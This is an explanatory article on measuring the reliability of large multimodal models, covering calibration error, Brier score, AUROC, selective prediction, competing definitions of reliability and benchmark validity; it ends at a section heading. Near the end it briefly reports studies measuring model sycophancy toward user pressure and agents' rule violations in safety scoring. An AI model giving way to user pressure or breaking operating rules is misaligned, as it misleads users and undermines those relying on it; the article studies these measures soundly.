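# How to assess the reliability of large multimodal models across tasks

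## Multimodal models, adapted tasks and the measures used

A large multimodal model is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Some researchers use the term more widely, to include systems that also produce images, audio or video. A user can give the model a picture and almost any instruction in ordinary language. *Large multimodal models evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the tests that researchers have built for such models. The tests range from counting objects in aerial photographs and reading the text on book covers to conversations of up to 27 turns about 20 images, and some are specialised for fields such as medicine and law.

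Many of the standard measures of reliability come from work on classifiers, which are much narrower systems than multimodal models. An image classifier only assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It gives every class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If a classifier for cats and dogs gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, its answer is "dog" and its confidence is 0.9. The answer is right if it matches the label a person gave the photograph. With a few thousand labelled photographs, we can measure how often the classifier is right and whether its confidence can be trusted.

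A large multimodal model has no fixed task, no list of classes and no single probability for its answer. It computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, but the same claim can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording is not the probability that the claim is true. Researchers therefore often fine-tune or prompt the model to do an adapted task, which is a narrow task with known answers and a fixed list of classes, such as image classification. How far the results apply to a model that answers in free text is a separate and difficult question.

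### Two families of model

The survey *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023) lists four architectures for models that combine vision and language. Two of them account for most of the work on reliability.

The first is the dual encoder. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, which gives $N^2$ possible pairings, of which only $N$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point in the same direction) of the real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2 - N$.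 With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step compared about a billion pairings. A model trained this way is called a contrastive model. It scores how well an image and a text match but does not generate text.

A large multimodal model is built around a language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical three-part design. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of features. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the user's words and generates the answer one token at a time.

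The two families overlap. Qwen3-VL's vision encoder began as SigLIP-2, a model similar to CLIP, and LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes. In the other direction, *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) starts from Qwen3.5, a later Qwen model, removes the layer that produces text, and uses the internal vector at the last token as a summary of the input that can be compared with other vectors. A finding about contrastive models may therefore well be relevant to the encoder inside a large multimodal model, but it does not automatically apply to the model's answers, which also depend on a language model and a good deal of further training.

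### Three ways to make a classifier of a broad model

The oldest way to adapt a model to a task is further training. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes pretraining a model on a large and varied dataset, fine-tuning it on the training examples of one task, then testing it both on data like those examples and on data that differ from them. Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. A variant that takes less computation leaves the model unchanged and fits only a linear layer on its features, which turns the vector for an image into one score per class. Radford and colleagues did this with CLIP. Both methods produce an ordinary classifier, so every classifier measure applies. However, the results then depend on the new training examples as well as the pretrained model, so poor confidence estimates may be due to the fine-tuning rather than the pretrained model.

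Contrastive models allow a second route, which needs no training examples for the task at all. (The term for this is zero-shot.) The tester writes a short text for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in, and computes the similarity $s_k$ between the image and the text for class $k$. A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

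The constant $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. CLIP learns its value during training.

The reliability of a zero-shot classifier depends on both the wording and the choice of labels. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. The classifier's confidence also depends partly on which labels the tester lists, because each probability is relative to the others on the list. Suppose the scaled scores $s_k/\tau$ for a picture are 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". The softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. Adding "wolf" to the list, with a score of 4, lowers that probability to 0.71 for the same model and picture.

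The third route, for a model that writes text, is to ask it for the class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, distinguish three forms of the question. In the open-world form, the prompt contains no class list, only a few sample answers to show how specific the reply should be, and a text encoder then matches the reply to the nearest class name. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt offers a few options, usually four, one of which is correct. In the closed-world form, the prompt contains the full class list, which for ImageNet is 1,000 names. Even then, the model may write a name that is not on the list. The tester can count such a reply as wrong or map it to the nearest listed name, and this choice can change the measured accuracy.

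A prompt can suppress expressions of uncertainty that a reliability study could use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a paper on how closely machine vision resembles human vision, includes the prompt given to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, which says in part, "If uncertain, guess the most likely class. Never apologise or mention uncertainty." This instruction is sensible for counting correct class names, but it produces a bare name with no hedge or probability. The tester then has to get a confidence from another source, such as the token probabilities, a number that the model writes on request, or the agreement among repeated answers.

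### Ten answers and their scores

The basic measures need only a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, so they can in principle apply to written answers as well as to classes. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe the same reduction for classifiers with many classes, where one keeps the probability of the top class and ignores the rest. This loses information. If a diagnostic system gives a benign tumour 50% and an aggressive cancer 10%, the 10% should be right too, but a measure based only on the top answer cannot detect an error there.

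Consider a model that has answered ten questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. It takes no account of confidence.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of right answers. Answers at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins. In the notation of Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, with $N$ answers in bins $b_1, \dots, b_M$:

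$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_m) - \text{conf}(b_m)\bigr|$$

In the example, the gap is 0.1 for the answers with 0.9 confidence and 0.2 for the answers with 0.6 confidence. Each bin holds half of the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The model is overconfident in both bins, but ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.15.

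A model can have low ECE and still not be useful. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half cats and half dogs. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help the user distinguish the cats from the dogs.

The Brier score penalises that kind of emptiness to some extent. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

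$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence, four of them right, and five at 0.6, two of them right. At 0.9, each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 2.25, so the score is 0.225. Kumar and colleagues note that the score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that concerns sharpness. Here the squared calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025, and the sharpness term is 0.20. Replacing the two confidence levels with other values cannot reduce the sharpness term. It would shrink if the share of right answers in each group were closer to 0% or 100%.

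AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures confidence ranking. It is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. The 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, which pair the 4 right answers at 0.9 with the 3 wrong ones at 0.6. Confidence is tied in 10 pairs, which contribute 5, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 2. AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

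Selective prediction puts the ranking to use. The model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and a person or another system takes the remaining questions. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give the two quantities that describe the outcome. For a threshold $t$, with $e_i = 1$ if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right:

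$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge t], \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge t]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge t]}$$

Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the threshold at 0.9, the example model answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. With the threshold at 0.6, it answers everything and selective risk rises to 40%. Traub and colleagues add generalized risk, which divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, including unanswered ones. At the 0.9 threshold, it is 10%. Selective risk matters to a patient who has just received one of the model's answers, while generalized risk is closer to what a hospital would want to know about all its cases.

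Tied confidence scores need some care. Only two thresholds make a difference in the example, so the curve of risk against coverage has only two points. Some software nevertheless treats each answer as a separate step, a flaw that *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found in an existing implementation. In the example, this would make the first step cover 10% of the questions at a risk of either 0% or 100%, depending on which of the five answers at 0.9 came first in the file. Models that write their own confidence as a round number will produce many such ties.

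### Why one measure cannot replace another

In the next table, the ten answers stay the same, six right and four wrong, and only the confidence attached to them changes, so accuracy is 60% throughout. ECE is calculated with ten bins of equal width, and the last column uses the strictest threshold at which the model still answers at least one question.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Selective risk (coverage) |
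|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 | 20% (50%) |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9, 0.4 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 20% (50%) |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 40% (100%) |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.98 for wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0% (60%) |

The second row shows a successful correction of the confidence, with ECE falling to zero and the quality of the ranking unchanged. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted constant, is a common correction of this kind. The third row is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, yet its model is the best choice for a selective system, because a threshold at 0.99 lets through every right answer and no wrong one.

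*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines both ECE, which measures calibration, and AUROC, which measures ranking, because they suit different uses of generated answers. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer with 90% confidence needs calibration, because the decision depends on that number. If a user has time to check a third of the answers, a good ranking is what they need to choose which ones, and the scale of the numbers hardly matters.

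AUROC does not reflect accuracy. A model that is right on 95% of questions and one that is right on 30% can have the same AUROC, because the measure depends only on how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, not on how many there are of each. For this reason, Traub and colleagues argue that AUROC is not a complete score for selective prediction. They also object to the Brier score because it mixes ranking with calibration, so a better score may come from a change that does not improve the choice of which answers to withhold. Selective risk reflects both accuracy and ranking, but only at one threshold at a time.

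A report on a model should probably give at least accuracy, ECE and either AUROC or the selective risk at a stated coverage, because a single figure is not enough to assess reliability.

### The number of bins and the size of the sample

Accuracy is a simple count, but ECE is an estimate of something that no finite test shows directly. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the ideal version for a yes-or-no prediction. If $Z$ is the model's probability and $Y$ is 1 or 0 according to the outcome, then

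$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z\,|\,\bigr]$$

Calibration error is the average gap between each exact confidence value and the true frequency of right answers at that value. Real classifiers rarely produce the same value twice, so estimating this frequency requires pooling neighbouring values into bins. Pooling and the small number of answers in each bin introduce different kinds of error.

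Wide bins hide calibration errors in opposite directions, because overconfidence and underconfidence offset each other in the average. Merging the two bins in the example leaves ECE at 0.15 because the model is overconfident in both groups. Average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.60. If four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right, the model would have been underconfident by 0.2 in that group and overconfident by 0.1 in the other. ECE would still be 0.15 with two bins, but 0.05 with one. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the binned error can never exceed the true error.

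Narrow bins, by contrast, can overstate the calibration error. If the ten confidences differ slightly (0.901, 0.902 and so on) and each bin is narrow enough to hold only one answer, every bin's accuracy is either 0% or 100%. Near 0.9, the gap is about 0.1 for each right answer and 0.9 for the wrong one. Near 0.6, it is about 0.4 for each right answer and 0.6 for each wrong one. ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.39, although the model has hardly changed.

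Sample size matters even with sensible bins. With five answers at 0.9, the share correct can't be closer to 90% than 80% or 100%, so the bin shows a gap of at least 0.1 however good the model is. Chance can widen the gap. If a perfectly calibrated model gave five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6, its ECE would average about 0.14, so the example's ECE of 0.15 is no evidence of poor calibration. With 500 answers at each level, the same model would average about 0.014, and an ECE of 0.15 would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) study this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* and point out that it is most severe for perfectly calibrated models, the ones a tester would most like to recognise.

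The best number of bins is therefore a compromise that depends on the sample. Roelofs and colleagues find that it grows with the sample size, and they recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers over the more usual bins of equal width. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, finds the same trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities, where ECE is defined differently. Too few bins average the errors away, while too many leave too little data in each bin to distinguish a real error from noise. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator of the squared form of ECE can be dependable at a finite sample size.

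An ECE means little without the number of answers, the number of bins and how the bin boundaries were set. Values from different papers are not comparable if these differ, and a small difference between two models on a few hundred questions may be noise.

### Unfamiliar data and unlisted classes

All of these measures describe a model on one set of test questions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or tune a model and the data it is later given. Tran and colleagues illustrate the main kinds with pictures of dogs. Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given a drawing of one. Subpopulation shift occurs when a classifier trained on every breed is given only terriers. A tester computes accuracy, ECE and AUROC on the new data and compares them with the old values.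 Confidence that was well calibrated on the photographs may be far off on the drawings, and a threshold chosen to hold selective risk at 5% may no longer do so.

What counts as a shift is clear for a classifier with a known training set, but much less clear for a model trained on images and text from all over the web. That training data very probably included drawings of dogs, for example, and outsiders can seldom check.

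An open-set input belongs to none of the classes the model can choose from. In the example of Tran and colleagues, the classifier knows only dog breeds and the picture shows a coyote. Every available answer is wrong, so the model should have low confidence. Testers often score this with AUROC too, but here it measures the chance that a picture from a known class gets higher confidence than a picture from an unknown one. A model can do well on this measure but poorly at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on familiar pictures, so a reader who sees only "AUROC" in a table needs to check which comparison it refers to.

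The coyote is difficult only because the prompt restricts answers to the listed breeds. A large multimodal model could write "coyote" without that restriction, so whoever wrote the prompt is partly responsible for an error on such a picture.

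## Why there is no single definition of reliability

Reliability has no exact formula, unlike ECE, AUROC and selective risk. Researchers disagree even about whether a reliable model has to be accurate.

### Definitions in use

Tran and colleagues define reliability as the ability to work consistently across real-world settings. They borrow the term from reliability engineering, which deals with risk assessment, testability and fault tolerance. A reliable model predicts well, represents its own uncertainty, generalizes to new kinds of data, and adapts to new tasks from few examples, all without being customized for each task. Adaptation matters to a developer who will train the model further, but not to someone who only types questions into it.

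*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) defines a model that answers questions about pictures as reliable if it is highly accurate when it chooses to answer. One of the paper's motivating cases is a user with a visual impairment, who probably can't check the answer against the picture. By this definition alone, a model that answered one question in a hundred and got it right would be perfectly reliable, so the paper adds that the model should abstain as little as possible.

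Park, Julistiono and colleagues, in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, define reliability for a single input. They look at its representation, the vector that an encoder computes for it, and call the representation reliable if the models built on top of it tend to be right about that input. For an input $x$, a set of encoders $\mathcal{H}$ and a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

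$$\text{Reli}(x; \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \text{Perf}_t\bigl(Y_t(x),\, y_t\bigr)$$

$Y_t(x)$ holds the predictions for task $t$, one per encoder, and $y_t$ is the right answer. Reliability depends on the set of tasks, $\mathcal{T}$. Suppose an encoder preserves the breed of a dog but loses the lettering on its collar. The encoder's representation of the photograph is reliable if $\mathcal{T}$ contains only questions about breeds, and unreliable if it contains only reading tasks. Reliability also depends on the performance measure. For numerical predictions, Park and colleagues suggest the negative of the variance among the predictions, which is higher the more closely the encoders agree, even if they agree on a wrong value.

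The most detailed recent definition concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps, for example by browsing the web or changing a customer's booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions drawn from the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and measures them with twelve metrics. The table gives one metric, or a combination of them, for each dimension.

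| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does it cope with rephrased instructions, tool failures and changed formats? | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | 1 minus the Brier score |
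| Safety | How much harm do its violations of the rules do? | 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity |

Accuracy is deliberately absent from the list. An agent that fails a task in all five of its runs has $p = 0$ and a consistency of 1 on that task, while an agent that succeeds in four of the five has a consistency of 0.36. Robustness can also be higher for a less accurate agent. If rephrasing lowers one agent's accuracy from 40% to 38% and another's from 90% to 81%, their robustness scores are 0.95 and 0.90, although the second agent is still right more than twice as often.

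Tran and colleagues would not call an agent reliable if it always fails. Rabanser and colleagues leave accuracy out of their reliability score because they wanted to know whether reliability had kept pace with accuracy in 15 models released over about two years. They found that reliability had improved only a little. If the score had included accuracy, any gain in accuracy would have appeared as a gain in reliability. The separation seems right for that purpose, but the score would mislead someone choosing a system to buy unless they also looked at accuracy.

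Much of this scheme also applies to a multimodal model that answers questions about pictures, since a tester can repeat a question, rephrase it or alter the picture. The parts about tool failures and the order of actions do not apply to a single answer. The list of dimensions is also not settled. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) has six, with recoverability and governability added for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

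### Two models with the same accuracy

Even when everyone accepts the same ten answers as the test, they can still disagree about reliability. Model A, from the earlier example, gets four of five answers right at 0.9 confidence and two of five at 0.6. Model B gives the same answers but assigns 0.6 confidence to every one. In the earlier table, B has the better ECE, but A has the better AUROC and Brier score.

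If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an unanswered question 0, A scores 3 by answering only when its confidence is 0.9 (four right, one wrong). B has no way to choose among its questions, so it scores 2 by answering all of them or 0 by answering none.

A's advantage depends on the user knowing where to set the confidence threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $k$, an answer with confidence $c$ has an expected value of $c - k(1-c)$, which is positive when $c$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$. At $k = 1$, this threshold is 0.5. A user who trusted A's confidence scores would therefore accept all ten answers and earn 2 points, the same as with B. A user who had seen labelled results would know that only 40% of A's answers at 0.6 are right, and would decline them.

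| Cost of a wrong answer | A, best threshold | B, best threshold | A, numbers believed | B, numbers believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the best threshold, A never does worse than B, whatever the penalty $k$ for an error. If the user takes the confidence scores at face value, A does worse whenever $k$ is between 4 and 9, because A assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. So even for selective prediction alone, which model is better depends on the penalty for an error and how the user sets the threshold.

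### The weights on tasks

A model that can do many tasks raises a further problem. Suppose models C and D answer questions about photographs and charts, with the same coverage on both. The table shows their selective risk.

| Model | Photographs | Charts | Half photographs | 80% photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2% | 14% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| D | 5% | 8% | 6.5% | 5.6% |

D is better for an even mixture, and C is better once photographs make up more than two thirds of the questions, though neither model has changed. Such a reversal is possible whenever each model outperforms the other on at least one task. If one model scores higher on every task, it ranks first under any set of positive weights.

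Weighting every test equally does not avoid the choice, because the result then depends on how many tests of each kind the tester happens to include. If the tester adds two more photograph tests with the same results as the existing one and averages all four equally, C moves ahead with 5% against 5.75%.

The weight given to each test can change how models rank on real benchmarks. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of the spatial understanding that robots need. Two pairs of tests ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. When they replaced each pair with its average, so that it counted as one test, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o rose nine places and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the second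 ranking is the correct one. The scores measure capability, and some come from developers' own reports, which they did not check systematically, but the same weighting problem applies to reliability.

A measure that looks factual can also contain weights. The safety score of Rabanser and colleagues counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, though few operators would consider the two equally acceptable.

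Measured reliability also depends on the choice of test questions and the accuracy of the answer key. An agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because they contained errors. Predictability improved for nearly every agent on the remaining 26.

### Fixing the use and counting the cost

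The most direct way to choose a definition of reliability is to specify the model's use first. If a hospital knows which questions its staff will ask, how often they will ask them, and how much harm an error would do, it can calculate the expected harm from each model's errors and choose the model with the lowest.

Whitehead and colleagues turn this into a score called Effective Reliability. An answer that is at least partly right scores its accuracy, an entirely wrong answer scores $-k$, and an abstention scores 0. These scores are averaged over all questions. At $k = 1$, model A scores 0.3 and model B scores 0.2. Either model could score at most 0.6, its accuracy, by abstaining on exactly the questions it would get wrong. Whitehead and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation questions, which is fairer than choosing it on the same ten answers being scored. They report results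 for $k = 1$, 10 and 100.

Even this measure depends on what counts as "wrong". The test compares each reply with ten human answers and gives partial credit for matching a few of them. A reply that matches only one of the ten scores 0.3 and so avoids the penalty for wrong answers, however large that penalty is. This is reasonable for "what colour is the sofa?" but would be a poor rule for reading the dose on a medicine bottle.

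When the use is known, I think this reply is correct and makes a general definition unnecessary. It helps the developer of a large multimodal model much less, because the developer doesn't know what people will ask. Reporting results under several error penalties deals with one unknown, but the mixture of tasks is still unknown.

### Proper scoring rules

Another reply is to use a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the model reports the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer's real chance of being right is $q$ and the model reports $c$, the expected score is

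$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The expected score is lowest at $c = q$, so a model can't improve it by overstating or understating its confidence. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalizes B's uniform confidence, which is an advantage.

However, there are many proper scoring rules, and they can rank models differently. The logarithmic score, also called negative log-likelihood, is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. On the original numbers, both this score and the Brier score favor A, whose logarithmic score is 0.65 against B's 0.67. If A instead reports 0.99 where it reported 0.9, its Brier score becomes 0.238, still slightly better than B's 0.240, but its logarithmic score becomes 0.84, much worse than B's 0.67. Most of that 0.84 comes from one wrong answer at 0.99.

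The reason is that each rule contains an assumption about costs. For an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0,

$$(c-y)^2 = 2\int_0^1 \Bigl( t\,\mathbb{1}[c>t,\,y=0] + (1-t)\,\mathbb{1}[c\le t,\,y=1] \Bigr)\,dt$$

Here $t$ is the confidence above which a user accepts an answer, equal to $k/(1+k)$ in the earlier notation. The user loses $t$ by accepting a wrong answer and $1-t$ by declining a right one. The Brier score thus averages these losses over users with every possible threshold, all weighted equally. The logarithmic score replaces the constant weight of 2 with $1/(t(1-t))$, so it gives more weight to users with very high or very low thresholds. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give users with each threshold, and most people who report a Brier score have probably not considered whether equal weights suit their own users.

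Accuracy also affects the Brier score. A model that always reports 0.95 and is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475, far better than B, although its confidence is just as useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score alone, so their predictability score partly reflects accuracy, even though they aim to keep the two separate.

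### Worst cases and profiles

A tester who doesn't want to choose weights can report each model's result on its worst task. This favours D over C, because D's worst selective risk is 8% and C's is 14%. The approach is well suited to rare, serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat any deterioration in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

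The worst case depends on which tasks the tester includes. If the tester adds handwritten notes, where C has a 15% risk and D a 30% risk, C becomes the safer choice by this measure, even for a user who never photographs a note. Testing more tasks also makes a high worst-case error rate more likely by chance. If a model's true error rate is 10% on each of twenty tasks and the tester checks 50 answers per task, the highest measured error rate will typically be about 18%.

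Reporting a separate figure for each dimension loses less information than reporting a single overall score. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models on both of their benchmarks. AUROC had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant, and in some of the newest models it had worsened. A developer who looked only at calibration would have missed these AUROC results.

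A profile still leaves the user to choose between models that win on different lines, as A and B do. It can also lead the user to count the same strength twice. *PRISM-VLM*, a 2026 benchmark for small vision-language models, has seven lines in its profile, including one for performance on single questions and one for performance on bundles of several questions. It reports a correlation of 0.95 between these two across 42 models, so winning on the second adds little to winning on the first. I would still choose a profile over any fixed total, provided that it includes accuracy and the user knows roughly which lines matter for the job.

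### A common factor

All of these difficulties would shrink if the different measures rose and fell together. A model that was good on one would be good on the others, and any sensible weights would give nearly the same ranking. Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such a pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes how the method, which comes from psychological testing, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. In the simplest version, the standardised score of model $i$ on test $m$ is

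$$x_{im} = \lambda_m f_i + \varepsilon_{im}$$

where $f_i$ is the model's level on the common factor, $\lambda_m$ is how strongly the test reflects it, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is everything else.

The evidence for a common factor in the capability of text models is strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor, but notes that other researchers have found three factors or several components.

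The share of variance explained is smaller in Navasardyan and Davtyan's multimodal data. Their first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, explained 55.2% of the variance in 12 spatial tests. It had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the first component of nine general tests, so it seems to measure mostly general capability.

It is less clear what such a factor represents. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard of text models and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. The factor also depends on which models are in the sample. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) compared the sub-skills in MMBench, a broad multimodal test. Most pairs had correlations above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models,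 but correlations were markedly lower among the 50 strongest. A common factor is therefore least informative about the strongest models, which are the ones most people would consider using.

The method also has the weighting problem. Suppose two of three tests give identical results and the third is unrelated to them. The first principal component then explains two thirds of the variance but gives the third test a weight of zero. If the identical tests measured accuracy and the third measured confidence ranking, the "common factor" would contain no information about confidence.

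The biggest gap is that these factors come from tests of capability, and there is some evidence that reliability behaves differently. In the *PRISM-VLM* profile, sycophancy (the tendency to give way to pressure from the user) had a correlation of at most 0.26 in absolute value with every other measure. The number of questions a model initially answered correctly explained only about 4% of the variation in its sycophancy score. Establishing a common factor of reliability requires data on calibration, ranking and selective risk for many models on the same tasks. The data Tran and colleagues collected for the composite score of their PLEX models are closer to this.

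### What multimodal benchmarks measure

A factor or an average is also only as good as the tests it is computed from. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into several kinds, including convergent validity, which means that results should correlate with those of tests of similar things, and discriminant validity, which means that they should not correlate with those of tests of different things.

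Agreement between benchmarks is, on its own, weak evidence that a benchmark is valid. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) supports the validity of its visual test with correlations of 0.81 and 0.93 with two existing benchmarks, but a general factor would produce high correlations among almost any tests. For example, the first component of the spatial tests that Navasardyan and Davtyan studied has a rank correlation of 0.95 with MMStar, a general benchmark not designed to measure spatial understanding.

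Many multimodal questions can be answered without the picture. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models only the text of the questions and took eight responses to each. It puts text-only solvability at 51.2% on MMMU, a widely used test of college-level knowledge, though some of that is presumably lucky guessing among the options. A single accuracy figure hides this defect, as well as the wrong answer keys and predictable option positions reported in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026).

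Sorting the questions by what they require is difficult too. For *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks by whether they could be answered from the picture alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. Their sorting method, the best of those they compared, agreed with the human labels 61% of the time, against 25% for random choice. Its results also depend on the models it uses. If those models interpret molecular diagrams badly, for instance, the method may overestimate how much a question needs both sources.

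This affects reliability because robustness and poor validity can look the same. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) used POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture. The study deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random before the language model received them, and the accuracy of two of the models fell by only about 3%. That would be a robustness score of about 0.97, but it could equally mean that the questions can be answered from very little of the picture.

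Lan and colleagues replaced the object in the picture with an unrelated one and asked the same question. The right answer was now always "no", yet the six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The models do use the picture, since their accuracy fell to near chance without it. But a model that keeps reporting an object that is no longer there is not robust in any sense a user would want, and a test that only degrades the picture would have given it a high score.

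## Test batteries that average many reliability measures

In 2022, Tran and colleagues tested Plex, a family of models from Google and the University of Oxford, on many reliability measures and averaged the results into one score. It was the most complete early attempt at a general reliability score. The models are now outdated, and none of them could take an image and a question together as input.

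### How Plex arrived at one score

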